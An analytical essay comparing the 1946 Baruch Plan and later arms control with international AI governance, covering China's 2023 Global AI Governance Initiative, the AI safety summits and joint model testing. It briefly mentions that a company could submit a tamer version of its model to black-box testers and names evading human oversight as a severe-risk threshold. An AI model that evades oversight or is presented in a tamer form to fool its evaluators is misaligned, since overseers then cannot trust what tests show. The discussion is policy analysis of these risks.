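In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch proposed putting all atomic technology under international control. Baruch, a financier, was the U.S. representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He had adapted his proposal from a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal. The board's best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

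Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed a new international authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and to license and inspect the rest. The reasoning was that peaceful and military atomic work shared most of their stages, so an inspector who found a national plant could not easily tell what it was for. If the authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, the discovery of one run by anyone else would be a warning.

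One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. Its staff would have free access to member countries. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto it. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

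The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to build them only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch gave no date and left the stages to the authority's future charter. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, finds that American negotiators never defined the conditions more precisely than "effective safeguards". Acheson had written earlier that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop production even when the authority opened. President Harry Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

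Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to ensure compliance. The Security Council veto would remain intact.

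Gromyko cited the ban on poison gas as proof that such conventions were possible. According to a July 1946 newspaper report, *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past), the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that thirty countries had signed the gas protocol of 1925, yet all the major states had continued their research and held large stocks of gas before and during the war.

### Why each order favoured its author

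The advantage in each plan is clear from where the two countries would have stood if the agreement had collapsed after the first steps.

| Order of steps | Position of the United States after a collapse | Position of the Soviet Union after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Control first, bombs last (Baruch) | Keeps its bombs and plants, and knows where Soviet uranium lies | Has no bomb, and has revealed its uranium deposits |
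| Bombs first, control later (Gromyko) | Has no bombs, though it keeps its expertise | Keeps its large army and a bomb project that nobody has inspected |

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe the sequence of stages the United States proposed as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process halfway without losing much. Baruch was therefore asking Moscow to surrender its formal veto over punishment while Washington kept an informal veto over the whole scheme.

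The formal veto mattered to Moscow because it had few allies at the United Nations. When the commission voted in December 1946 on a report based largely on the American proposals, ten of its twelve members approved and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. American officials should have understood the Soviet objection. Wu recounts that Washington had supported the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter because it would not let an untried organization send American forces into action without American consent.

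Baruch also gained little by insisting on the point. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, which no voting rule could make much easier to carry out. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the phrase was worth exploring, but the Americans did not pursue it.

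American fears about the sequence the Soviets proposed were just as reasonable. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs even in 1947, but its defence depended on them.

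Other sequences were possible between these extremes. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a plan in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete, so both sides might have made concessions at the same time. The United States could also have stopped making bombs during the talks, a sacrifice that would have made its offer more credible. Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, analysed that option in a 1946 memorandum, which The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture* (2012) discusses. The United States instead continued production and tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than a month after Baruch's speech.

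### What the records show about motives

The Americans had mixed motives for their plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the people who framed the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed it could work. They suggest that Baruch hardened its terms to avoid looking like a messenger for other people's ideas, to reduce the risk if Moscow cheated, and to protect private industry. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

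American overconfidence probably also played a part. US estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ran from 5 to 25 years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, just over three years after the talks began. Wu suggests that the long estimates encouraged Washington to think it could get international control on its own terms.

The best Soviet evidence is a set of telegrams between Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 7 November 1946, Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it didn't mention international control. He proposed adding a point about inspection, and Stalin agreed two days later. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned in October that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to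 oppose verification altogether. The Soviet Union thus added inspection to its proposal at least partly to answer criticism.

Holloway sees no sign in this close attention that the two men thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its nuclear monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up making a bomb, and that Stalin had understood Truman would not give up his.

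Gromyko's verdict is a late recollection, and most of the telegrams date from the last months of 1946, when both positions had hardened. These records cannot show how Stalin would have answered a better offer a year earlier. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of September 1945, Henry Stimson had urged Truman to think beyond the country's "momentary superiority". He also warned, correctly, that the Soviets might already have begun a secret arms race.

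The Soviet and American governments each had good reason to suspect the other. Molotov told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly, which was a fair description of its early stages. American officials doubted that Moscow would accept serious control, and Stalin's bomb programme supports that doubt. But Stalin would probably have refused a more balanced plan too, so the Soviet refusal is poor evidence of how unfair the Baruch Plan was.

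Writers who apply the episode to AI often pass over that point. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance, and infer that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. This is sound advice for writing a proposal, but an incomplete explanation of what happened in 1946. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) draws the gentler lesson that talks can fail even when excellent people negotiate in the best of faith. That description fits Lilienthal's consultants better than it fits Baruch's superiors or Stalin.

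### Arms control pursued for advantage

An agreement can succeed even when both sides want an advantage from it. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, produced the first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, treats the agreements as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. But the historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger used the talks to improve the American position.

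The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, while Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. The United States led in technology, including accuracy and the ability to put several warheads on one missile. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Moscow had its own reasons to sign, since the agreements acknowledged it as an equal and restricted American missile defences.

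ControlAI's reading and Maurer's are compatible. Nixon could want an advantage and still value a more predictable competition, just as the Tsar could fear both war and the price of artillery. Because a proposal can be both sincere and self-serving, evidence that the proposer would gain is not enough to justify a refusal. The receiving government also needs to know whether it would be better off with the agreement than without it, and what it would have lost if the proposer withdrew halfway through.

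### How far the comparison with AI holds

The order of concessions matters for AI too. If Washington asked Beijing to open its frontier models to inspectors now in return for looser chip controls later, China would bear the risk of the deal collapsing, as the Soviet Union would have under Baruch's plan. If the United States loosened its chip controls first, it would bear that risk instead. Some agreements avoid the problem because neither side has to give anything up first, as with the 2024 American and Chinese statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

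Wu also notes that foreign inspectors on Soviet soil might have found targets to attack and weaknesses to exploit. Some Chinese experts in 2026 similarly feared that joint tests would expose their companies. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

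Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. But some of the differences change how a government should read a rival's motives.

In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. In late 2026 China and the United States both have frontier models, and the American lead is a matter of months, so neither can offer to give up a monopoly. A promise to give up a dangerous model would also be hard to check. Inspectors can watch engineers dismantle a bomb, but anyone with access to a trained model's files could have kept a copy. Chips are easier to count, and Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker suggesting that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as past nuclear ones if they concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods in time.

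The danger was also much clearer after Hiroshima. Soviet diplomats could attack Baruch's terms, but they could hardly claim that he had invented the threat. Several authors in Hatz's review note that governments agree less about the risks of AI. A government that doubts the danger has an extra reason to suspect the proposer of some other purpose.

States controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, which had little proven commercial value, whereas companies build most frontier AI and earn money from it. A halt would therefore reduce the leading country's income as well as its military potential, so an offer to stop first could be more convincing than Baruch's offer to disarm last. But companies make safety proposals too, and a foreign government may not know whether a proposal serves a company's interest or a state's.

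Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their relations are much less zero-sum. The American chip controls imposed since then make the second claim harder to defend.

Finally, once a country can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate, more warheads do not make it much safer. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would likewise add little. Without such a point, each government has reason to worry about relative gains for as long as an agreement lasts.

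## China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. China was behind its main competitor, as Russia had been when it proposed an arms freeze in 1898, but China did not propose a freeze. The Initiative's eleven short clauses set no limits, deadlines or penalties. Several concern who may have AI and who may write the rules for it.

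Xi mentioned the Initiative in the science and technology passage of his speech. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, that passage also included a plan for 100 joint laboratories with partner countries. Within a week, China sent the text to the United Nations with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

### What the clauses would require, and of whom

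The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has only one clause that deals directly with keeping advanced AI under control. In it, Beijing proposed a testing system based on levels of risk and said that developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it always stays under human control, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

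These duties would apply to every developer and fall most heavily on those with the most capable models, which in 2023 were mainly American companies. But the clause does not define the levels of risk or specify who would test systems and what would happen to those that fail. A government could comply by pointing to existing rules. China already had some, including an auditing system and a database of AI incidents, as Huang notes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, an article published in the days after the announcement.

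A separate clause calls on countries to work together to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and criminal groups, which would help every government. The initiative also says that all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible with military AI. That applies equally to China and the United States but doesn't prohibit either from doing anything specific.

The initiative's demands on sovereignty are firmer. Under it, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. An American chatbot offered in China would have to follow Chinese rules on political speech, and a Chinese chatbot offered in France would have to follow French law. Companies must usually obey local law anyway,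 so the clause changes little in practice. Its main effect would be to give international approval to a principle that protects governments from foreign AI but not citizens from their own government's use of AI.

The clause on access conflicts most clearly with American policy. It would give all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and disruption of the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The United States was restricting chip exports, so the clause would have required it to change its policy, and China would have gained the most.

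The earlier example, in which a leader at 100 and a follower at 80 each gained 10 points a year, shows why Washington would object. The follower would draw level after ten years if access to better chips raised its growth to 12 points, or if its own growth stayed at 10 and the leader's fell to 8. Both countries would end up less capable in the second case, but an official concerned with relative gains would see little difference between lifting the chip controls and slowing American companies down.

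In the same clause, China called for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies under open-source terms. This would help those behind in AI, including many poor countries, at the expense of companies that sell access to closed models. It is also hard to reconcile with the demand for permanent human control, since a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. Another difficulty is that, according to an editor's note in Huang's article, the Chinese internet regulator had recently banned Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.

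The last clause calls for developing countries to have more representation and a greater voice, and for help to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. Developing countries have much more weight there than in the G7 or the OECD, two groups of mostly rich democracies to which China does not belong. The United States and its allies would therefore lose some of their ability to settle the rules among themselves. But China could not impose rules on them, because another clause provides for decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Any large country could use that wording to block a rule or to justify ignoring it.

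The remaining clauses cover privacy, discrimination, ethical review, the use of AI to prevent AI risks, and a general commitment to human wellbeing. Few Western governments would have objected to them. In *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article*, Zheng (2023) sorted the eleven proposals into four on development, three on security and four on governance. Two of the three security proposals are the ones on privacy and discrimination.

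### What the English version leaves out

The Chinese original differs from the official English in a few important places. It requires foreign suppliers to accept the host country's legal jurisdiction as well as obey its laws. It opposes using *advantages* in AI technology to manipulate opinion, which directs the complaint at whoever is ahead. It also condemns obstruction of other countries' AI only when the obstruction is malicious. Washington could reply that its chip restrictions are not malicious because they are meant to keep chips from China's military.

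The English version is therefore milder on two points and harsher on one, which does not look like an attempt to hide a tougher text from foreigners. The Chinese version opens its call for countries to exchange information and build common standards with "we reiterate", where the English has "we call on", so Chinese readers could see that some of this was not new.

Huang also noticed that earlier Chinese statements in English referred to AI "safety", while the Initiative uses "security". He suggests that Beijing may have been moving towards more practical concerns. That is possible, but a translator's habit could also explain the change, since both words translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*.

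### Whether it can have been a reply to the chip rules or to Bletchley

On 17 October, the day before Xi's announcement, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the aim was to limit China's military modernization. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* pointed out the one-day interval when explaining why the Initiative mattered.

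China cannot have drafted the text in response to that rule. The state-run newspaper Global Times was quoting it at length in English by the afternoon of 18 October, in *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023). A statement from the head of state covering topics from privacy to military AI takes more than a night to approve.

Beijing knew that a new US export rule was coming. Freifeld and Alper (2023), in *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month*, reported in early October that American officials had told their Chinese counterparts to expect an update around the first anniversary of the original controls of 7 October 2022. Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* made some details public before the rule appeared. The initiative's drafters could have had the coming restrictions in mind without knowing their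 exact terms.

Both dates also have ordinary explanations. China had said by mid-September that it would host the Belt and Road forum in October. American officials wanted to publish near the anniversary and to avoid the weeks just before a November summit in San Francisco that they hoped Xi would attend. A suspicious Chinese official could also have concluded, on equally thin evidence, that Washington chose the first day of China's forum to spoil it.

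Earlier Chinese documents are better evidence of the Initiative's origins than its release date is. Its main demands appear in *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (Chinese government, 2022), issued in November 2022, and in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), a speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023. Other demands appear in *Proposal of the People's Republic of China on the Reform and Development* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), dated 13 September 2023.

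| Subject | Earlier Chinese position | Position in the Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI always under human control (November 2022) | Unchanged |
| Testing | Evaluation over a system's whole life, and a human able to stop it at critical moments (July 2023) | Testing by level of risk, with no mention of a way to stop a system |
| United Nations | The "main channel" for governing AI (September 2023) | Adds support for discussing a new institution |
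| Exclusion | Against exclusive groups and malicious obstruction (November 2022) | Adds monopolies, coercive measures and the supply chain |
| National differences | Ethical rules suited to each country's conditions (November 2022) | Adds sovereignty as a principle for foreign suppliers |

The complaint about exclusion appeared in print less than six weeks after the first American chip controls. In July, Zhang had accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony. The Initiative's objections to coercive measures are best understood as a reply to a year of American policy, though the rule of 17 October made them topical. China took up the idea of a UN institution after others had proposed it. According to China Daily (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres had already welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI at the July meeting.

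The Bletchley summit is a more likely influence on the timing. The British government had been preparing its AI Safety Summit since the summer, and Huang found it striking that the Initiative appeared two weeks before the summit and ahead of further G7 talks on AI. The Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. The passage of Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui's speech quoted in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) follows the Initiative's opening clause almost phrase for phrase. China probably wanted to have its own position ready before attending a meeting whose agenda others had written. But most of that position was older than the British plan, so the summit explains the Initiative's timing better than its content.

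### How Americans and other outsiders read it

Many readers saw the initiative as a response to US chip controls. Huang thought that China was defending its access to AI because it was falling behind on the most advanced systems. The Diplomat, in *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference* (2023), called the access clause an implicit critique of the controls. It described the document as a whole as more a collection of vague proposals than a policy. The Chinese newspaper Global Times also made the connection, contrasting the initiative with an American "blockade" in its headline.

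The initiative can also be read as a Chinese bid to lead the developing world. Huang thought Beijing was using it both to court developing countries and to resist American restrictions. In *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described a wider effort by China to win developing countries' support for its claims to global leadership.

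Analysts disagree about how well this has worked. Audrye Wong, in War on the Rocks (2026), lists the Initiative among several proposals that have gained China diplomatic ground. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026) finds that developing countries use Chinese AI and attend Chinese seminars but have not endorsed Beijing's programme. Both could be right if these countries are taking only what is useful to them.

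Basu also argues that China is writing norms to suit its own political system. He says Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants global rules to mirror those of the Communist Party. In his view, the United States did much the same when it shaped the rules of the early internet around democratic values and the interests of Western companies. His evidence comes mostly from later Chinese initiatives, but the 2023 sovereignty clause is consistent with his argument.

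The American government's public comments that autumn were about Chinese influence in general. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, testified to the Senate on 15 November. *State plans to lead by example in tech diplomacy politics* (Nextgov, 2023) reported that he said one of the three pillars of American AI diplomacy was constraining authoritarian efforts to shape the technology. In his written *Statement for the Record* (Fick, 2023), he spoke of strengthening American global leadership on AI. A Chinese official could have quoted either remark as proof that Washington wanted to write the rules itself.

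Senator James Risch, a Republican, said at the same hearing that he doubted China or Russia would follow any voluntary norm that went against their interests. Fick answered that the State Department was "not naive" about this, according to The Washington Times (2023).

*Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, accused China of lying in the clause on disinformation, because people linked to the Chinese state were already using generative AI to create and spread disinformation. If so, the clause is a poor guide to Chinese conduct. Huang gives a similar example from 2021, when China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned its own practices. Such cases are good reasons to give little weight to Chinese promises that nobody can check. They are weaker evidence about the testing clause,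 because a government can deceive foreigners on social media and still want to keep control of its own AI.

Others took the safety language more seriously. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes the Initiative as one such signal. The quotation joins the sentence on using AI to prevent AI risks to the one on a UN institution, omitting the demand between them for a greater voice for developing countries. Huang also saw room to cooperate on frontier risks, and thought democracies could do so without being naive about Chinese motives. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research institute, sees in China's international AI policy both a desire for global governance that supports Chinese technology and a fear of being cut off from foreign technology.

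The Diplomat foresaw that the Initiative would face a problem largely unrelated to its contents, because Washington and its allies had been very reluctant to join earlier Chinese initiatives when doing so might look like support for an international order led by China. This reluctance resembles reactive devaluation, but it also has a sound basis, since signing a proposal gives prestige to the country that made it, whatever the terms. Two weeks after the Initiative, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which shares many of its points on human oversight, transparency and bias. The comparison is imperfect because the Bletchley text, unlike the Initiative, had no clause against coercive measures.

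### The Chinese account and the case for believing it

China explains the initiative by saying that AI presents dangers to everyone and that everyone should therefore help govern it. A spokesperson called the initiative a constructive approach to "universal concerns" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Ma Jihua, an industry analyst in Beijing, told Global Times that countries lagging in AI should not have to obey rules set by others.

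Gao Lin, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, connected the safety clauses to the complaint about chips. In remarks to Chinese and foreign journalists on 24 November, he asked how countries could govern AI together if they could not develop it together, according to Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*.

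This argument has some merit. A country without advanced chips can do little to help test advanced models, and a country that others are trying to hold back has less reason to trust their rules. But an American official could take the argument to mean that China would cooperate on safety only once the chip controls were gone. More chips would also let Chinese companies build dangerous systems sooner, whatever Beijing intended.

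China went to Bletchley and signed the declaration two weeks after the new chip rule, without insisting on or getting relief from the controls. At Gao's briefing, an official from the industry ministry welcomed the dialogue on AI that Xi and President Joe Biden had just agreed to hold. These two steps are the best evidence for taking the Initiative at face value, though neither required China to give up much.

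China's consistent safety language also counts in its favour. In its 2022 position paper, China asked governments to plan for worst cases and to avoid the premature use of technologies with serious consequences. In the 2023 speech, Zhang warned against letting AI become "a runaway wild horse". Beijing was making these points before it had a summit audience to impress. Yet none of these three warnings appears in the Initiative, a far more prestigious document. The drafters may have wanted a text that many governments could accept, or they may have cared more about the other clauses.

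### Which suspicion fits

Nothing in the Initiative would preserve one country's lead in AI. China was behind, and it asked for equal rights to develop AI, with no limit on how far anyone could go. The text gives only slightly more support to the suspicion that China wanted to slow a competitor. Risk-based testing might have burdened American companies first, and a serious duty to release models openly would have hurt them more than their Chinese rivals, but the Initiative imposes neither. Its demands on Washington would mostly have helped China develop AI faster. An American official could reasonably object to that, but it is different from trying to hold the United States back.

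The suspicion about shaping standards fits the Initiative much better. The document has few hard limits and a good deal about who takes part, where they meet and how they decide. Chinese officials also used it to shape standards at home. In early November 2023 Gao told a national standards committee to treat it as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization.

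The 2023 initiative is mainly defensive. It gives China no special role, and its consensus rule would have let China and the United States block each other's standards. There is strong evidence that China wanted to stop others from writing the rules without it. Its later proposals for new institutions are stronger evidence than this document that it wanted to write the rules for everyone else.

The Initiative is weak evidence that China was sincere about safety, because a government that cared only about chips and influence could have published the same words without giving anything up. Washington could have learned more by responding only to the testing clause, proposing specific risk levels and a shared list of tests while keeping its chip controls in place. A Chinese refusal would have suggested that China did not mean the clause seriously, though fear of espionage could also have explained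 it. Acceptance would have been stronger evidence of sincerity, since China would have taken on duties without getting the access it wanted.

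## The AI safety summits and the network of safety institutes

Western governments were much more willing to join China in describing the dangers of frontier AI than in measuring them. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, China and the United States signed the same statement about those dangers. A year later, the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of government institutes that test frontier models, and did not invite China.

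| Meeting | Text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on thresholds for severe risks | Attended but did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Mission statement of the institutes' network | Not invited | Joined | Joined |
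| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

China and the United States both signed the summit texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, which did not oblige anyone to test a model or withhold one.

### The invitation to Bletchley

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Britain's invitation to China as a strategic choice that caused significant controversy. In the week before the summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss publicly urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could expect it to keep an agreement. Sunak said that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try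 to engage all the leading AI powers.

Truss's objection has little force against a declaration with no obligations to break, but it matters more when governments share test methods or results. Britain's compromise reflected that difference. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) reports that Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies to test models before and after release.

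Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the declaration (UK government, 2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. By signing, China showed that it would discuss such risks outside the United Nations, its usual forum. At the same summit, Britain and the United States announced the first two government institutes for AI safety.

### Seoul and San Francisco

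At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone make chemical weapons or to evade human oversight. China attended in person, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory, and The Independent reported that it did not sign.

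The British announcement welcomed China's participation but did not explain why China had not signed the Seoul statement. China may have declined because the statement went further than Bletchley's, with signatories agreeing to try to define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous without safeguards. It may also have mattered that the smaller group of governments best equipped to find that point had agreed a day earlier, without China, to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Beijing may equally have wanted to avoid commitments that could burden Chinese companies, though one of them, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 developers that signed separate safety commitments at Seoul.

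The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* had already noted that China was not on the list.

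Political reluctance explains China's exclusion better than the fact that it had no national safety institute at the time. France was a founding member of the network even though it did not announce its own institute until January 2025. Adan and colleagues wrote before the meeting that the United States and its allies might not want to include the Chinese government, and that Washington in particular had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. They proposed admitting China as a non-voting associate, or admitting individual Chinese scientists and research centres as observers. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists.

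### How a test becomes a standard

The network does not set formal standards, but Adan and colleagues expected it to spread common practices that standards bodies would later adopt, and to build agreement on what counts as an adequate test. They also suggested a small secretariat with permanent seats for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States. To Beijing, that would look very much like an attempt to shape standards. However, the suggestion came from think tank researchers, who also wanted to give China a limited role.

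A rule that treats both countries alike can still let the leader design the test. In the earlier example, the leader is at 100, the follower is at 80 and each gains 10 points a year. If testing becomes compulsory at 105, the leader must start testing after six months and the follower after two and a half years. For two years, only the leader has models to test, so its experts decide what to measure and what counts as failure.

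The testing rule would delay the leader and the follower equally. If the tests take three months, the leader loses that time first, and the follower's lag shrinks from 24 months to 21. The lag returns to 24 months when the follower goes through the same tests. The follower could still reasonably complain that it must pass a test it had no part in writing.

The two countries also test for different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese and foreign tests in a report that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes. CAICT found that the methods overlap, but foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It gave loss of control over future AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered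 the danger very severe but unlikely soon. A standard built around loss of control would therefore make Chinese companies spend effort on a danger that an important Chinese adviser ranks fairly low. American companies would have a similar complaint about a global standard that required tests for socialist values.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts also question why the United States should lead the discussion. They believe that China already has fairly comprehensive AI rules, while the United States lacks a basic federal framework. American experts answer that state laws, such as California's SB 53, and existing consumer protection rules already apply to AI.

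The complaint about narrow membership has support outside China. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes, published a report on AI safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 experts contributed. According to Concordia AI, they observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border tests of frontier models. They proposed a UN-centred system with shared tools and testing platforms. Their observation about testing is correct, although the conference had an interest in the proposal.

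Western officials and researchers can reply that tests must start where the dangerous capabilities are. The British and American institutes test models from companies in their own countries, for example to see whether a model could help with a biological or cyber attack. Companies give the institutes access voluntarily, and Adan and colleagues think this is probably because the British and American governments can pressure companies based in their territory. American experts add that rules written after a catastrophe may come too late.

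American companies face the tests first, which is a good answer to the suspicion that testing is meant to slow China. But this is a poor argument for keeping China out of the network. Adan and colleagues name China as the most notable country near the frontier that is outside the network, whereas Kenya, a founding member, has no frontier developer.

### The fear that joint testing is espionage

Testers learn more about a model when they have deeper access to it. In a black-box test, they send questions and read the answers. In a white-box test, they can also examine the model's internal parameters, and perhaps its code and training data, but anyone who copies the parameters has a copy of the model.

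In 2026, some Chinese experts feared that joint tests would be used to gather intelligence on AI companies, and they also worried about sensitive industrial and government data. Geopolitechs expects China to treat a demand for deep white-box inspection as crossing a red line. But promises based on black-box tests are hard to verify, since a company could submit a tamer version of its model. The Baruch Plan's call for inspectors posed a similar dilemma for Moscow.

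The Chinese worry has some basis in how Western testing is organized. Adan and colleagues think safety institutes are well placed to run tests with national security implications because they combine technical skill with links to government. They suggest that the most sensitive methods might be shared only among countries that already share intelligence. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. In March 2025 the department placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed organizations. A Chinese company could reasonably ask who else in the department would see its test results.

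Western governments have a similar fear about China. Adan and colleagues expected institutes to withhold the details of a model's design and the techniques for drawing out its full abilities, because a rival could use them to build stronger systems. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers were sceptical of technical cooperation for much the same reason. So each side has reason to suspect that the other would learn more from a joint test than it revealed.

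Geopolitechs does not name the worried Chinese experts or describe a joint test that leaked anything, so it is hard to know how widely officials share the fear. The fear is also much less plausible for open-weight Chinese models, which American testers can already examine without an invitation from Beijing. Unreleased models, training data, code and government uses are still secret.

Joint work on an open model would reveal few secrets. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used Inspect, testing software from the British institute, to evaluate frontier risks. Chinese and Western testers could run the same software on the same open model, each on their own computers, and compare the scores. A government could not easily cite espionage as a reason to refuse. But these tests would not show what the most capable unreleased models can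 do, and a new danger would probably appear first in those models.

### Paris, New Delhi and the American change of course

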